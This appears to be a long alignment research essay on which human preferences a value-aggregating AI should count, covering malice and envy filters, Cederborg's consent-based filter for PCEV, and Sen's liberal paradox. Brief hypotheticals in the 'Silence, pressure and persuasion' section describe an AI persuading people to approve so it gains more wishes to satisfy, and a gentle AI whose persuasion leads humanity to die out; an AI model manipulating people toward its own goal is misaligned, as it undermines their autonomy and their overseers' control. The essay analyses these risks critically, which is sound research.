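This defence of laundering works well for someone like Yudkowsky's Fred, who would be horrified by his own hatred if he saw it clearly, but much less well for a fanatic who is proud of his hatred. If the AI ignores the fanatic's wish, it can't honestly claim to be acting on what he really wants. To justify ignoring it, the AI needs Harsanyi's reason or some other reason that the fanatic doesn't share.

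### Envy and malice in machines that learn

Russell applies Harsanyi's idea to machines. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* restates the three principles of his 2019 book: the machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out uncertain what they are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. Taken literally, the first principle would have the machine help sadists too. In the book, Russell suggests that designers could make a cautious exception and have machines ignore a person's wish for others to suffer. In his formula, this means replacing any negative C, the weight a person gives to another's wellbeing, with zero.

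He finds envy harder. Alice may have nothing against Bob and still mind that he is better off than she is. Russell adds a term for this, in which E is the strength of her envy:

u(Alice) = w(Alice) + C × w(Bob) − E × (w(Bob) − w(Alice))

Collecting the terms gives (1 + E) × w(Alice) + (C − E) × w(Bob), so envy reduces the weight Alice gives to Bob's well-being, just as malice does. Pride in being ahead of him has the same effect. But much ordinary self-esteem depends on such comparisons, and a machine that ignored all of them would ignore much of what people care about.

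A machine may not even be able to tell envy from malice. If Alice is malicious but not envious, with C = −0.5 and E = 0, her utility is w(Alice) − 0.5 × w(Bob). If she is envious but not malicious, with C = 0 and E = 1, it is 2 × w(Alice) − w(Bob), exactly twice the first utility. Doubling all of someone's utilities doesn't change any of her choices, even between gambles, so the malicious Alice and the envious Alice always choose alike. But a machine that ignores malice and respects envy should disregard Bob's well-being when serving the malicious Alice and count it as a negative when serving the envious one.

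The machine could also ask Alice, since what she says is behaviour too. But she would then have a good reason to describe her malice as envy. A system that learns from choices would have this problem, unlike the perfectly informed AI in the thought experiments.

Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* discusses an earlier stage, when developers train the AI. Human preferences are one possible source of spite, and developers could filter out human feedback that could select for it, which may take little effort. A less spiteful AI might be easier for others to exploit, but the Center doesn't think this risk outweighs the case for filtering.

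### Hard cases

**All heretics should suffer.** This wish names nobody, but it passes the formal test for Steve and every other heretic. It is also clearly external in Dworkin's sense. Harsanyi's filter is less reliable here, because the fanatics may believe they are doing justice. Edge's *Antisocial Preferences* distinguishes antisocial preferences from punishment in economic games, some of which let players destroy each other's money. Antisocial players will make others worse off even at a cost to themselves, out of something like spite or envy. Economists treat this separately from altruistic punishment, where a player punishes someone for breaking a social norm, which is what the fanatics would say they are doing.

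*Norm-endorsement utilitarianism and the nature of utility* (Baron, 1996) offers a way to exclude them. Baron asks which moral norms people would endorse if they had no moral commitments yet, and concludes that they would want norms that satisfy their nonmoral goals. A wish to punish heresy is a moral commitment, so it wouldn't count. Baron's test would still count a sadist's enjoyment of other people's pain, which Harsanyi excludes, so designers might want to use both tests. Baron's test would also exclude some good wishes, such as a free man's wish to end slavery out of moral conviction, although the slaves' own wish for freedom would count.

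A general law can affect only one person. Suppose a town bans brass instruments after ten at night, and only one resident plays one. If his neighbours would still want the ban after he moved out and another brass player moved in, they probably care about noise. If they would lose interest, the ban is about him, despite its general wording. But even a ban with impartial motives is about him on the formal test if his playing and its noise both belong to his circumstances. On the same reading, laws against burglary are about each burglar, so giving people a say over every preference about themselves would give burglars a say over those laws.

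**A parent's wishes for a child.** The hopes Anna's mother has for her are about Anna under every definition, but ignoring such wishes could do harm. A newborn wants milk and sleep, and her parents want her to learn to read. An AI that ignored every external preference would learn only that she wants milk and sleep. If the child hasn't been conceived yet, the formal test has no existing person whose circumstances it could change, so a couple's wish for a musical child isn't about any particular person.

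On the formal test, a wish about a monument is about nobody as long as the monument belongs in z, with the weather and the moon. Steve might argue that the monument is part of his life because he cares so much about it. But if somebody else cares just as much, it would have to go on both people's lists, and then we couldn't change one person's circumstances while keeping the other's fixed. The monument can therefore go on at most one list, and strength of feeling can't determine which when both people care equally. Ownership could, if Steve had bought the monument, but then the answer would depend on property law.

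A person's reputation consists mostly of what other people think of her. Counting it among her circumstances gives her a say over what other people believe, but excluding it implies that a wish for everyone to believe she is a thief isn't about her, which seems absurd. Death makes the question harder. Franz Kafka asked his friend Max Brod to burn his unpublished manuscripts, but Brod published them. Readers who are glad he did bear Kafka no ill will, so Harsanyi's filter doesn't exclude their wish. Whether that wish is about Kafka depends on whether a dead person still has circumstances and whether his papers are among them.

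Suppose the AI leaves Dave alone but makes a perfect copy of him, and everyone wants the copy to stop liking knuckle-cracking. If the copy is a new person, the preference is about the copy, who will presumably object just as Dave would. If the copy counts as Dave, then Dave's circumstances now include two bodies that may come to disagree, and somebody has to decide which of them speaks for him. The AI could also hurt Dave by mistreating other minds he cares about, even if none of them resembles him.

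**Matching or differing.** The formal test gives no settled answer about Ben's wish for the doors. The wish isn't clearly personal or external either, because repainting his door or Anna's could fulfill it. We might call it a wish about Ben if he would repaint his own door, and about Anna if he wants her to repaint hers. But that would require knowing how he wants his wish fulfilled, and his utilities for finished worlds don't include that information.

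| Case | Formal test | Dworkin's line | Harsanyi's filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dave's knuckles | About Dave | External on the broad wording, unclear on the narrow one | Keeps the wish unless it comes from ill will |
| All heretics should suffer | About every heretic | External | Unclear if the motive is justice |
| A ban that affects one trumpeter | Depends on whose circumstances include the noise | Personal for neighbours who want to sleep | Keeps it unless they want to spite him |
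| A mother's hopes for her child | About the child | External | Keeps them |
| A shared monument | About nobody, if it is in z | Unclear | Keeps wishes without malice |
| Reputation after death | Depends on what belongs to the dead | Unclear | Drops malicious wishes only |
| A copy of Dave | Depends on whether the copy is Dave | External | Keeps the wish unless it comes from ill will |
| Matching a neighbour's door | Depends on the description | Unclear | Keeps it unless it comes from envy |

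Dworkin's broad line is the simplest way to protect Dave, but it ignores many wishes that come from love. Harsanyi's line counts those wishes, so it doesn't protect Dave from the wishes of well-meaning neighbours. The formal test only sorts wishes by whom they concern, so designers who use it still have to decide what to do with a wish about Dave.

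## Ignoring a preference about someone unless that person approves

In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, Cederborg proposed changing PCEV so that the AI would ignore a preference about a person unless it is concern for that person's well-being or that person would approve of the AI taking it into account. This rule would protect everyone whose preferences the AI learns from. Both conditions can be interpreted in different ways, so he meant the proposal to cover a large family of designs. Amartya Sen had earlier suggested something similar, but in his version people choose which of their own preferences should count.

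### How the filter works

A reader who reviewed the 2023 post wanted a smaller example and suggested five people, some cake and some spanking. Suppose four of the five only want cake. The fifth, Viktor, wants cake too, but he also wants to spank the others. The AI would sort their wishes as follows:

1. It finds the wishes that are about somebody else. Viktor's wish to spank the others is about each of them, while his wish for cake is only about himself.
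2. It keeps those that are concern for the person's well-being. If Olga wants Viktor to see a dentist, her wish counts whatever he thinks of it.
3. It keeps any others that the person would approve of counting. The spanking fails here, unless one of the four happens to enjoy it, in which case Viktor keeps his wish about that one person.
4. It combines what is left with whatever aggregation rule the designers have chosen.

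The person's approval in the third step only allows the wish to be counted. Steve might agree that his sister's wish for him to move closer should count and still hope that it is outweighed. If it prevails, he has no further say in the outcome.

The fourth step is harder than it looks, because the AI has to know what Viktor wants once his wish about the others is gone. If his utility is a sum of separate terms, the AI can delete one. But suppose he enjoys cake only while the others are being spanked. The AI then has to hold their circumstances fixed at some reference point and see what he wants under those conditions. In the notation used for the formal test, it replaces xᵢ, the other person's circumstances, with a reference value rᵢ:

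filtered uⱼ(x) = uⱼ(x with rᵢ in place of xᵢ)

If nobody is being spanked at the reference point, Viktor doesn't care about cake and has no wishes left, but if they are all being spanked, he wants cake very much. People's present circumstances are an obvious reference point, but using them makes Viktor's influence depend on what those circumstances happen to be when the AI starts.

### Rerunning the three rules

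Suppose the cake is worth 1 to each of the four and a spanking is worth −4. Under PCEV's random-dictator baseline, each of them expects 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−4) = 0 if talks fail, so they would do no worse by giving Viktor the whole cake. With the filter, the worst he can do is eat it all himself, which is worth 0 to them. Each of them now expects 0.8 if talks fail, so he can demand no more than a fifth of the cake.

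The filter has the same effect on Yudkowsky's example, where 99% of people expected −0.01 because the other 1% wanted to create Hell. If the AI ignores that wish, and whatever else the 1% want is worth 0 to everyone else, the baseline becomes

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99

and the 1% can demand 1% of the future instead of all of it. In the same discussion, Cederborg describes a man who would give up his wish to punish everyone in return for extra influence over distant galaxies. With the filter, he has nothing to give up and gets nothing extra.

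The figure of 0 assumes that the hostile group has no other terrible wishes. Someone might want the whole Earth covered in ice because he loves ice, and not care what happens to the people on it. The formal test doesn't count his wish as a preference about anyone, so the filter doesn't remove it. If the ice is 10 times as bad for the others as a good future is good, 1% of the population with this taste could demand 11% of the future. Tastes like this are presumably much rarer than hatred, so the filter still removes most of the danger.

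Under majority rule, 51% of people can no longer have the other 49% hurt simply because they want them hurt. Once that preference is ignored, the majority has no preference either way, so persecution loses by 49 votes to none. But the majority can still take everything the minority owns. Suppose a hundred people share a hundred acres equally. If 51 of them vote to divide the land among themselves, each gets about 1.96 acres instead of 1, and the other 49 get nothing. This vote doesn't depend on any preference about the minority. Each person in the majority wants more land and, with his own acreage held fixed, doesn't mind whether the minority has any. The minority could starve without anyone wanting them to, unless enough of the majority care about them to give up some land.

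The filter doesn't stop Bob, who values exactly one option, from dominating an AI that gives everyone's utilities the same variance. That option might be a successor AI that spends eternity arranging distant stars in a pattern, which he can want without having a preference about anyone else. He still outvotes 8 billion people if there are enough options. A more intrusive preference would give him less influence. If he demands a world in which every person is exactly as he specifies, and the AI holds people at their present circumstances, no option matches his ideal. All his filtered utilities are then 0, so he has no influence.

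Under this rule, it also matters whether the AI filters preferences before or after rescaling them. Suppose 99% of the variance in a fanatic's utilities comes from hatred and 1% from wanting a bigger garden. If the AI filters first, his wish for a bigger garden gets his entire share of influence and counts ten times as much, since its standard deviation rises from 0.1 to 1. A woman who cares mostly about her friends, and whose friends approve, still has little influence over her own garden. Rescaling first would avoid this, but people would then lose influence whenever somebody refused to let their wishes count.

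### For Dave's own good

In Cederborg's example, nobody gives a reason for wanting Dave to change. If they wanted it because they were worried about his joints, their wish would be concern for his well-being. The AI would then count it without his approval, and he would again be outnumbered by 8 billion people. If the AI changed him, it would lack SPADI by the standard of *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, although the filter was supposed to provide it.

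The worry about Dave's joints may be less of a problem than it seems. Donald Unger, an American doctor, cracked the knuckles of only his left hand for fifty years and reported in 1998 that he had no arthritis in either hand. Well-informed neighbours might stop worrying, and a powerful AI could probably look after Dave's joints without touching his character. Dave has a much bigger problem if the others think that a man who enjoys cracking his knuckles is living a worse life. Medical facts won't change their minds, and the AI can't give them what they want without changing him.

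People can also believe that their cruelty helps its victims. Augustine defended state coercion of the Donatists, a breakaway church, partly as a kindness to them. Fanatics who think that heretics *deserve* to suffer would fail the well-being condition, but those who think that suffering will save heretics' souls might pass it. If they do, PCEV's negotiations will again include the threat of Hell.

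Whether they pass depends on whose idea of well-being the AI uses. A research brief from a Munich institute, IEAI (2026), distinguishes people's preferences from their interests as alignment targets and mentions the idea that well-being increases as preferences are satisfied. On that view, changing Dave against his will could hardly count as concern for him, but the clause would allow little that he wouldn't approve of anyway. If the AI goes by his interests instead, it may count wishes about him that he hates, and somebody has to decide what his interests are.

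Most people are happy for others to wish them well. When the person would approve, the wish passes on approval alone, so the well-being clause changes the result only for people who would refuse or can't answer.

Overriding a refusal is sometimes reasonable. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill describes a man who is about to cross an unsafe bridge without knowing the danger. If there is no time to warn him, a bystander may pull him back without really infringing his liberty, since he doesn't want to fall into the river. A filter based on informed approval would let the bystander's wish through without a well-being clause, because the man would approve if he knew about the danger. The clause would be needed for a man who knows the bridge is unsafe and wants to cross anyway, but Mill would let him cross.

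Designers could drop the clause, or keep it but let people object. If approval means an actual answer, the versions compare as follows:

| Wish | Cederborg's rule | Approval only | Concern counts unless the person objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dave should change for his own good, and he objects | Counts | Ignored | Ignored |
| Steve should be cured of an illness, but nobody has asked him | Counts | Ignored until he approves | Counts until he objects |
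| A newborn should learn to read | Counts | Ignored | Counts |
| Steve should suffer for his heresy, and he hasn't answered | Ignored | Ignored | Ignored |

The last version looks best. It protects Dave, and it lets parents' hopes for a newborn count before she can talk. It works badly for people whose objections come from illness or despair. A man in a psychotic episode could cancel his family's wish that he get help, though the AI could still rely on his own deeper wishes.

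### What counts as approval

In Cederborg's rule, "would approve" could refer to Steve's actual answer, a prediction of it, or what a wiser Steve would say.

Asking Steve gives him the most control, but he couldn't review every wish separately. If everyone on earth had one wish about him and he spent a second on each, he would need about 250 years. He could approve wishes by category, as people do with privacy settings, or let an AI assistant review most of them. Asking him also reveals what other people want for him, which they might prefer to keep private.

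An AI that predicts Steve's answers instead of asking him avoids these problems. But Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". In his example, a man would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday, but on Tuesday he learns that it is valuable. It would be absurd for a court to make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday because he would have agreed on Monday. Similarly, predicted approval is useful evidence about what Steve wants, but he hasn't decided anything, and if the prediction is wrong, he may never find out. The perfectly informed AI of the thought experiments would make no such mistakes, so its predictions would protect Steve as well as his answers would. He might still mind not being asked.

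Extrapolated approval is riskier. Many smokers would probably approve of losing their taste for cigarettes if they had the perfect self-knowledge and better self-control that Arbital assumes. An extrapolated Dave might approve of losing his taste for knuckle-cracking, and the AI could then change the actual Dave while he shouted at it to stop. Isaiah Berlin warned in *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958) that rulers can bully people in the name of those people's "real" selves. Designers could require approval from both the actual and the extrapolated person. The actual Dave could then refuse a change, and the extrapolated Dave could stop him from agreeing to one he didn't understand.

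### Silence, pressure and persuasion

Under Cederborg's rule, a wish about someone that doesn't concern well-being counts only if that person would approve. If approval means an actual answer, silence counts as a refusal. This default can matter a great deal. In *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), Johnson and Goldstein asked Americans online whether they would donate their organs, and 42% were donors when they had to opt in, compared with 82% when they had to opt out. An AI would have billions of people to ask, and many would never answer, so whoever sets the default decides for them. Ignoring a wish seems right when the wish could hurt someone, because a person surprised that their silence counted as a refusal can still approve later.

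People may also approve under pressure. In one of Cederborg's variations on the PCEV example, half of the heretics are willing to convert. The fanatics spare those who convert, and in return the converts' delegates vote to punish the other heretics. The filter removes the threat from these negotiations, provided the AI works out what people would approve of if nobody were threatening them. Otherwise the heretics' fear of punishment could lead them to give the approval that lets the fanatics punish them.

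It isn't always clear what counts as a threat. Robert Nozick's essay *Coercion* (1969) distinguishes threats from offers roughly by whether a proposal makes someone worse or better off than they would otherwise have been. Suppose the 51% have taken all the land, and then offer food to any landless person who approves of their wish to humiliate him. This is an offer compared with starving, but a threat compared with having his acre back. A majority could therefore get around the filter by first taking what people need and then bargaining for their approval. To prevent this, designers would need a view about what each person was entitled to before the bargaining began.

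The AI itself might also try to persuade Dave to approve. Everyone else may want him to, but that is another wish about Dave, so the AI should ignore it unless he approves of that wish too. The AI could still have a reason to persuade him if it judges the future by whichever wishes will count then, because persuading Dave today would give it 8 billion more wishes to satisfy tomorrow. Designers could prevent this by having the AI disregard any approvals it has brought about when it judges outcomes.

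Honest persuasion may be the hardest kind to guard against. Cederborg imagines a cautious AI whose goal is to reduce suffering and which never deceives or manipulates anyone. It offers people a process of guided self-discovery, which most of them find deeply fulfilling. Nearly all of them come out believing it is best to have no more than one child. Every year a few more people ask for the process, until the population eventually dies out and its suffering ends. He uses the story to show that a gentle AI can still have a terrible goal. It also suggests that people's approval may do little to protect them from an AI that is good at helping them think.

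### Changing one's mind

The AI has to ask Dave before it changes him, because afterwards he will probably be glad of the change. He should also be able to withdraw his approval later. Withdrawing it can end continuing treatment, such as having his neighbours' wishes shape the music he hears, but it won't restore his character if the AI has already altered it.

Some people want to give approval that they can't later withdraw. Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), describes a young Russian socialist who will inherit large estates and means to give the land to the peasants. He is afraid that his ideals will fade, so he signs a document giving the land away, which can be revoked only with his wife's consent, and makes her promise to refuse even if he begs her. When he is older, he does beg her. An AI in a similar case would have to choose between the approval of the younger man and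 that of the older one. The young man can't bind his older self if approval is always revocable, but making it irrevocable leaves the older man bound by someone who no longer exists.

Taken literally, the filter also applies to a person's preferences about himself. Harry Frankfurt described an addict who craves a drug and hates his craving. The craving is a preference about the addict, and he might well disapprove of the AI taking it into account. The AI would then ignore the craving, unless it somehow counts as concern for his well-being. That seems right, although the AI would have to decide what to do when the craving is strong enough to make him approve after all.

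### Those who can't answer

Newborns, people in a coma and people with advanced dementia can't approve of anything. Doctors and courts usually rely either on the patient's best interests or on what the patient would have chosen. The second standard works well for a woman who has said she never wants a feeding tube, but it is almost no help with a baby, who has never had views on such things. A relative could approve on the person's behalf, but the preference may be the relative's own. If Anna's mother could speak for Anna as a child, she could approve her own wish for Anna to become a lawyer.

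The filter protects only the people whose wishes the AI learns from. Animals aren't among them, so a wish about a pig doesn't need anyone's approval. Moret's *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning* objects to the same limit in CEV and argues for extending the extrapolation to sentient non-humans.

New minds raise the same problem and could undo the filter's main success. In the punishment Cederborg imagined for his original example, PCEV creates 10¹⁵ minds for each heretic, designs them to make that heretic care about them as much as possible, and torments them. A fanatic might want this because the new minds would be heretics too. His wish is then about them and not about Steve, so Steve has no say over it. If the other 99% consider this outcome 100 times as bad as a good future is good, their baseline is back at −0.01 and the fanatics can demand everything.

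Designers could extend the filter to everyone who would ever exist. The AI would then have to predict what future minds would approve of, and whoever designs a mind can also choose what it approves of. Douglas Adams's novel *The Restaurant at the End of the Universe* (1980) features a cow-like animal bred to want to be eaten. Similarly, a fanatic could ask the AI to create heretics who approve of being punished. An AI that relied on approval alone would have to allow this, unless it also refused to create minds for the sake of their consent.

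### Refusing on purpose

Under Cederborg's filter, a person who refuses approval can stop the AI from counting other people's preferences about them, but can't rule out an outcome. This matters because some people would refuse everything. A commenter on the 2023 post suggested instead that the AI shouldn't be able to bring about any outcome containing someone who doesn't consent to being there. If this rule also covered newly created minds, it would seem to prevent the fanatics' punishment. But it would also let Gregg, who rejects every AI that fails to hurt heretics, block every decent outcome by refusing to be in it.

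People can still use refusals to bargain. Suppose each of the other 8 billion people would pay a cent for Dave to change. He could ask for up to $80 million for his approval, so even if he would settle for a million, he has a good reason to hold out for more. Many people would say that this is how consent should work, since a homeowner who doesn't want to sell can also name his price. But it rewards people for being irritating. An AI that reads minds could detect whether Dave was only pretending to love his habit, but that wouldn't stop someone from sincerely taking up an annoying habit in the hope of a good offer.

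When a preference is about many people, any of them can withhold approval. Suppose the hundred tenants of a block of flats want everyone to take a turn cleaning the stairs. If the AI counts this preference only when all of them approve, and each has an independent 99% chance of approving, the preference has about a 37% chance of counting. The AI could instead ignore only the part about the person who refuses, but then every tenant has a reason to approve of the others' turns and refuse their own.

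A group could also avoid the need for approval by changing what people want for themselves. Baum (2024) warns in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* that anyone who can manipulate a society's values can bias an AI that takes its values from that society. For example, a group that dislikes trumpet players could campaign to make people love silence. If the campaign worked, the AI would learn that millions of people sincerely want quiet for themselves, and it wouldn't need any trumpet player's approval to count that preference.

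## When personal rights conflict with unanimous wishes

The consent filter gives each person the power to stop other people's wishes about them from counting. In 1970 the economist Amartya Sen proved that if a rule gives even two people this kind of power, with the final word on one private matter each, then for some sets of preferences it must either go against a wish that everybody shares or choose nothing.

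### One book and two readers

Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, began with a common complaint about majority voting. If you would like pink walls, society should let you have them, even if most people would rather see them white. He turned this complaint into a very weak requirement and combined it with two others:

1. Unrestricted domain: the rule must reach a decision whatever people's preferences are.
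2. The Pareto principle: if everyone prefers one outcome to another, the rule never chooses the worse one while the better one is available.
3. Minimal liberalism: at least two people each have a pair of outcomes over which they are decisive. Whichever of the two they prefer, the rule never chooses the other while the preferred one is available.

No rule satisfies all three. In Sen's example there is one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, D. H. Lawrence's sexually explicit novel, and two possible readers, Prude and Lewd. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but he would rather suffer through it himself than leave it to Lewd. Lewd would enjoy the book, but he would enjoy making Prude read it even more. From best to worst, they rank the outcomes like this:

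- Prude: nobody reads, Prude reads, Lewd reads
- Lewd: Prude reads, Lewd reads, nobody reads

If the choice is between Prude reading the book and nobody reading it, only Prude's own reading is at stake, so he decides. He prefers that nobody read it, which rules out Prude reading it. Lewd likewise decides between reading it himself and nobody reading it. He prefers to read it, which rules out leaving it unread. That leaves Lewd reading it, but both men would rather Prude read it, so the Pareto principle rules that out too.

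The proof doesn't depend on the book example. Suppose one man is decisive between x and y and another between z and w. From best to worst, the first ranks the outcomes w, x, y, z, and the second ranks them y, z, w, x. The first man's right rules out y, and the second man's rules out w. Both prefer y to z and w to x, so their shared preferences rule out z and x, leaving no outcome. The same holds in a larger society if everyone else shares those two preferences. If the two pairs have one outcome in common, rankings like those in the book example produce the conflict. If the pairs are identical, the two rights conflict whenever the men disagree.

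The theorem doesn't imply that rights and unanimity always conflict. If neither man minded what the other read, Lewd would read the book and Prude wouldn't, and nobody would object. But according to Mapping Ignorance, the philosopher Hun Chung has proved that the conflict can still arise when the theory allows each person to understand the same events differently.

### Rights that conflict with each other

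In 1974 the philosopher Allan Gibbard found that personal rights can conflict with each other even without a unanimous wish. Suppose Anna and Ben each have the right to choose red or blue for their own front door. Anna wants the doors to differ, and Ben wants them to match. If both doors are red, Anna would rather have a blue one, so her right rules out two red doors. If hers is blue and his is red, Ben would rather have a blue one, so his right rules out that combination. In the same way, Anna's right rules out two blue doors, and Ben's rules out a red door for her with a blue one for him. Their rights therefore rule out every combination, even though Anna and Ben never both prefer one combination to another.

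Gibbard tried a weaker kind of right, which protects a choice only if the person would make it whatever the other person did. This removes the problem with the doors, because the colour Anna wants depends on Ben's, but it brings back the conflict with unanimity. Suzumura (2007), *Choice, Opportunities, and Procedures*, reprints two earlier papers by Suzumura on these results, including Gibbard's example of two men choosing colours for their bedroom walls. Mr A wants white walls for himself whatever colour Mr B has, but he cares even more that Mr B should have white walls. Mr B feels the same way about yellow. If each follows his own taste, A gets white walls and B gets yellow ones, but both would prefer A to have yellow walls and B to have white ones.

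This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by suiting themselves, whatever the other does, but both would do better if neither did.

### Waiving rights and trading them

Gibbard's own solution was to let rights lapse when using them would backfire. If Prude insists on not reading the book, Lewd can insist on reading it, and Prude likes that even less than reading it himself. Gibbard's rule therefore treats Prude's right as waived, and Prude reads the book. With the bedroom walls, both men lose their rights, and each has to live with a colour he dislikes. Suzumura finds this hard to accept. Neither man has agreed to anything, since the rule waives their rights on the grounds that, given their preferences, they would be wise to give way.

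The result also depends on when a right is waived. Gibbard's rule waives a right if using it could leave the person no better off than before. Jerry Kelly thought a right should be waived only if using it could leave the person worse off. Suppose Ben cares only about whether the doors match. If he repaints his door to match Anna's, she repaints hers, and he is no worse off than when he started. Under Kelly's version, Ben and Anna both keep their rights, which together again rule out every combination of colours. Suzumura proved that no rule can satisfy Kelly's version for all possible preferences. Under Gibbard's version, both lose their rights, and the rule may pick any combination.

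The two readers could make a deal instead of relying on a calculated waiver. Prude would read the book and Lewd wouldn't, which both prefer to Lewd reading it. But once Lewd has given up the book, Prude would rather not read it. So someone would have to check that he was really reading and not just turning the pages, which is the sort of intrusion personal rights are meant to prevent.

People who can predict each other's responses may not need an enforcer. Suzumura applies a theory of Nigel Howard's in which each person chooses a policy, such as "I'll accept yellow walls if you accept white ones", instead of a fixed action. The swap that both men prefer for their bedroom walls is then stable, but it isn't guaranteed, because the outcome in which each keeps his favourite colour is stable too. The theory doesn't help with the doors, since Ben is satisfied exactly when Anna isn't, so they have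 nothing to trade.

### Leaving some preferences out

Sen preferred to weaken the Pareto principle. In a 1976 paper, he distinguished between having a preference and wanting it to count in a collective decision. Suzumura makes this distinction precise by defining a liberal as someone who wants a preference to count only if it is compatible with everyone's choices about their own private matters. A liberal never has to give up preferences about his own private matters.

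One liberal is enough to resolve the conflict, because a unanimous preference must be shared by everyone. Under Prude's right, nobody reading the book ranks above Prude reading it. Under Lewd's right, Lewd reading it ranks above nobody reading it. Together, these rights imply that Lewd reading it ranks above Prude reading it. If Prude is a liberal, he still asks for his wish not to read the book to count, but he withdraws his preference for reading it himself over letting Lewd read it. The two men's preference for Prude reading it is then no longer unanimous, so Lewd gets the book. The result is the same if Lewd is the liberal.

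The drawback is that the conflict remains if nobody is a liberal. The outcome can also depend on who the liberal is. In the version with four outcomes, people's private choices don't determine the ranking of every pair, so someone has to rank the rest. Suzumura shows that x can win if one man is the liberal and z if the other is. The method also assumes that people's rights don't already conflict, but Anna's and Ben's do.

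Another option is to discount the preferences of meddlers. In 1975 Julian Blau called a person meddlesome if he cares less about his own private choice than about opposing somebody else's. The man who ranks the outcomes w, x, y, z is a meddler because his own choice is between x and y, which are adjacent in his ranking, while the other man's choice is between w and z, his best and worst outcomes. Prude and Lewd are also meddlers.

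This definition requires only rankings, so nobody has to measure how strongly people feel. But it doesn't distinguish nosiness from love. Suppose Anna's mother cares more about whether Anna becomes a lawyer than about whether her own curtains are blue or green. She ranks both outcomes in which Anna is a lawyer above both in which Anna plays the cello, so she counts as a meddler, as most parents would.

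Suzumura also considers keeping the Pareto principle and limiting rights, so that a person can't insist on an outcome if the alternative would be better for whoever is worst off. This avoids Sen's conflict, but it requires comparing how well off different people are and makes rights less secure. If Dave is happy but his most miserable neighbour would feel slightly better if Dave's character changed, Dave could lose his right to keep it.

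### Rights as permitted actions

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick argued that Sen was wrong to describe rights as ways of ranking outcomes. When people exercise their rights, they fix certain facts about the world, and society can then choose among the remaining possibilities. On this view, Prude has a right to decide whether he reads the book, but not a right to any particular overall outcome.

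In a 1992 paper with Gaertner and Pattanaik, Suzumura supports a similar view with an example. Two men each own a white shirt and a blue one and dress without knowing what the other will wear. The first wants to match. He would most like both to wear white, then both blue, then himself in blue and the other in white, and he would least like to be in white with the other in blue. The second wants to differ and would least like both to wear blue. If both are cautious and avoid their worst outcomes, the first wears blue and the second wears white.

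The man in blue would have preferred both of them to wear white. If he is decisive between those two outcomes in Sen's sense, the result violates his right, even though he chose his shirt and nobody interfered. Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura conclude that his right is the freedom to pick a shirt. If he were decisive over every pair of outcomes that differ only in his shirt, he could rule out all mismatches, a power nobody gets just from choosing what to wear.

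Gibbard's conflict disappears on this view. Anna and Ben each paint their own door, and any result respects both of their rights. But the conflict with unanimity remains. If each reader decides only whether he himself reads the book, Prude doesn't, Lewd does, and both would have preferred that Prude read it instead. Suzumura and Yoshihara note in *On Initial Conferment of Individual Rights* (2008) that proponents of these theories of rights never claimed to solve Sen's problem, and that later work by Deb, Pattanaik and Razzolini found several versions of the problem in them.

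Someone also has to decide which actions to permit. In Suzumura and Yoshihara's example, a smoker and a non-smoker share a train compartment. The railway company could allow the smoker to smoke and the non-smoker to leave, or it could allow smoking only with the non-smoker's permission. The smoker would most like to smoke alone, and the non-smoker would rather leave than breathe smoke. So under the first rule the smoker lights up and the non-smoker leaves, while under the second nobody smokes. Both rules let people choose freely among their permitted actions. In a 1992 reply to Gaertner and colleagues, Sen similarly argued that the important question is how society decides what to permit.

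Suzumura and Yoshihara propose that society choose the rules democratically, before people reveal their preferences about particular outcomes. This might help Dave, because his neighbours would probably be more willing to protect everyone's character if they didn't yet know that they would want to change his.

### What the consent filter does with the book

Suppose the AI uses the consent filter, each reader refuses to let the other's wish about him count, and neither wish comes from concern for the other's well-being. Each man's best outcome scores 2, his middle one 1 and his worst 0. When the AI filters one man's scores, it treats the other man as though he weren't reading.

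| Outcome | Prude, unfiltered | Lewd, unfiltered | Total | Prude, filtered | Lewd, filtered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody reads | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Prude reads | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Lewd reads | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

With the filter, the AI gives the book to Lewd. This result doesn't depend on the exact scores, because after filtering neither man prefers any other outcome. But before filtering, both men prefer Prude reading the book to Lewd reading it. So the filter violates the Pareto principle if we apply the principle to everything people want.

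This doesn't refute the filter. Under Sen's theorem, a designer who respects every unanimous wish can't also give both readers the final word on their own reading. The unanimous wish here also comes entirely from each reader's desire to interfere with the other. Prude is willing to read the book only to keep it from Lewd, and Lewd wants Prude to read it only because Prude would hate it. According to Suzumura, one lesson Sen drew from his theorem was that we shouldn't apply the Pareto principle without regard to people's motives. Anyone who thinks a shared preference deserves respect whatever the reasons behind it will still count the result against the filter.

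Motives also matter in Cederborg's version of the filter, which makes an exception for concern about well-being. In Suzumura's telling, Lewd wants to educate Prude. If the AI accepts this as concern for Prude's well-being, it counts Lewd's wish without Prude's approval. The outcomes in which Prude reads and Lewd reads then tie at 3 points each, and if Lewd felt a little more strongly, Prude would have to read the book.

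A voluntary trade can remove the loss. If each man approves of the other's wish about him, the AI goes back to the unfiltered scores and Prude reads, as both prefer. But approval doesn't guarantee this. If Prude hated the book enough to give the outcome where nobody reads a score of 4, that outcome would win by 4 points to 3, and Lewd would get the outcome he likes least. Lewd should therefore make his approval conditional on Prude reading. An AI that could accept and enforce conditional approvals would make such trades much easier, though it would also have to check that Prude reads the book.

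The readers may also choose not to trade. Lewd might enjoy the thought of Prude reading the book but still think it wrong to bargain for it. Under the filter, either man can refuse, so they decide whether their shared preference is worth acting on. A rule that always enforced unanimous wishes would make Prude read the book without asking him.

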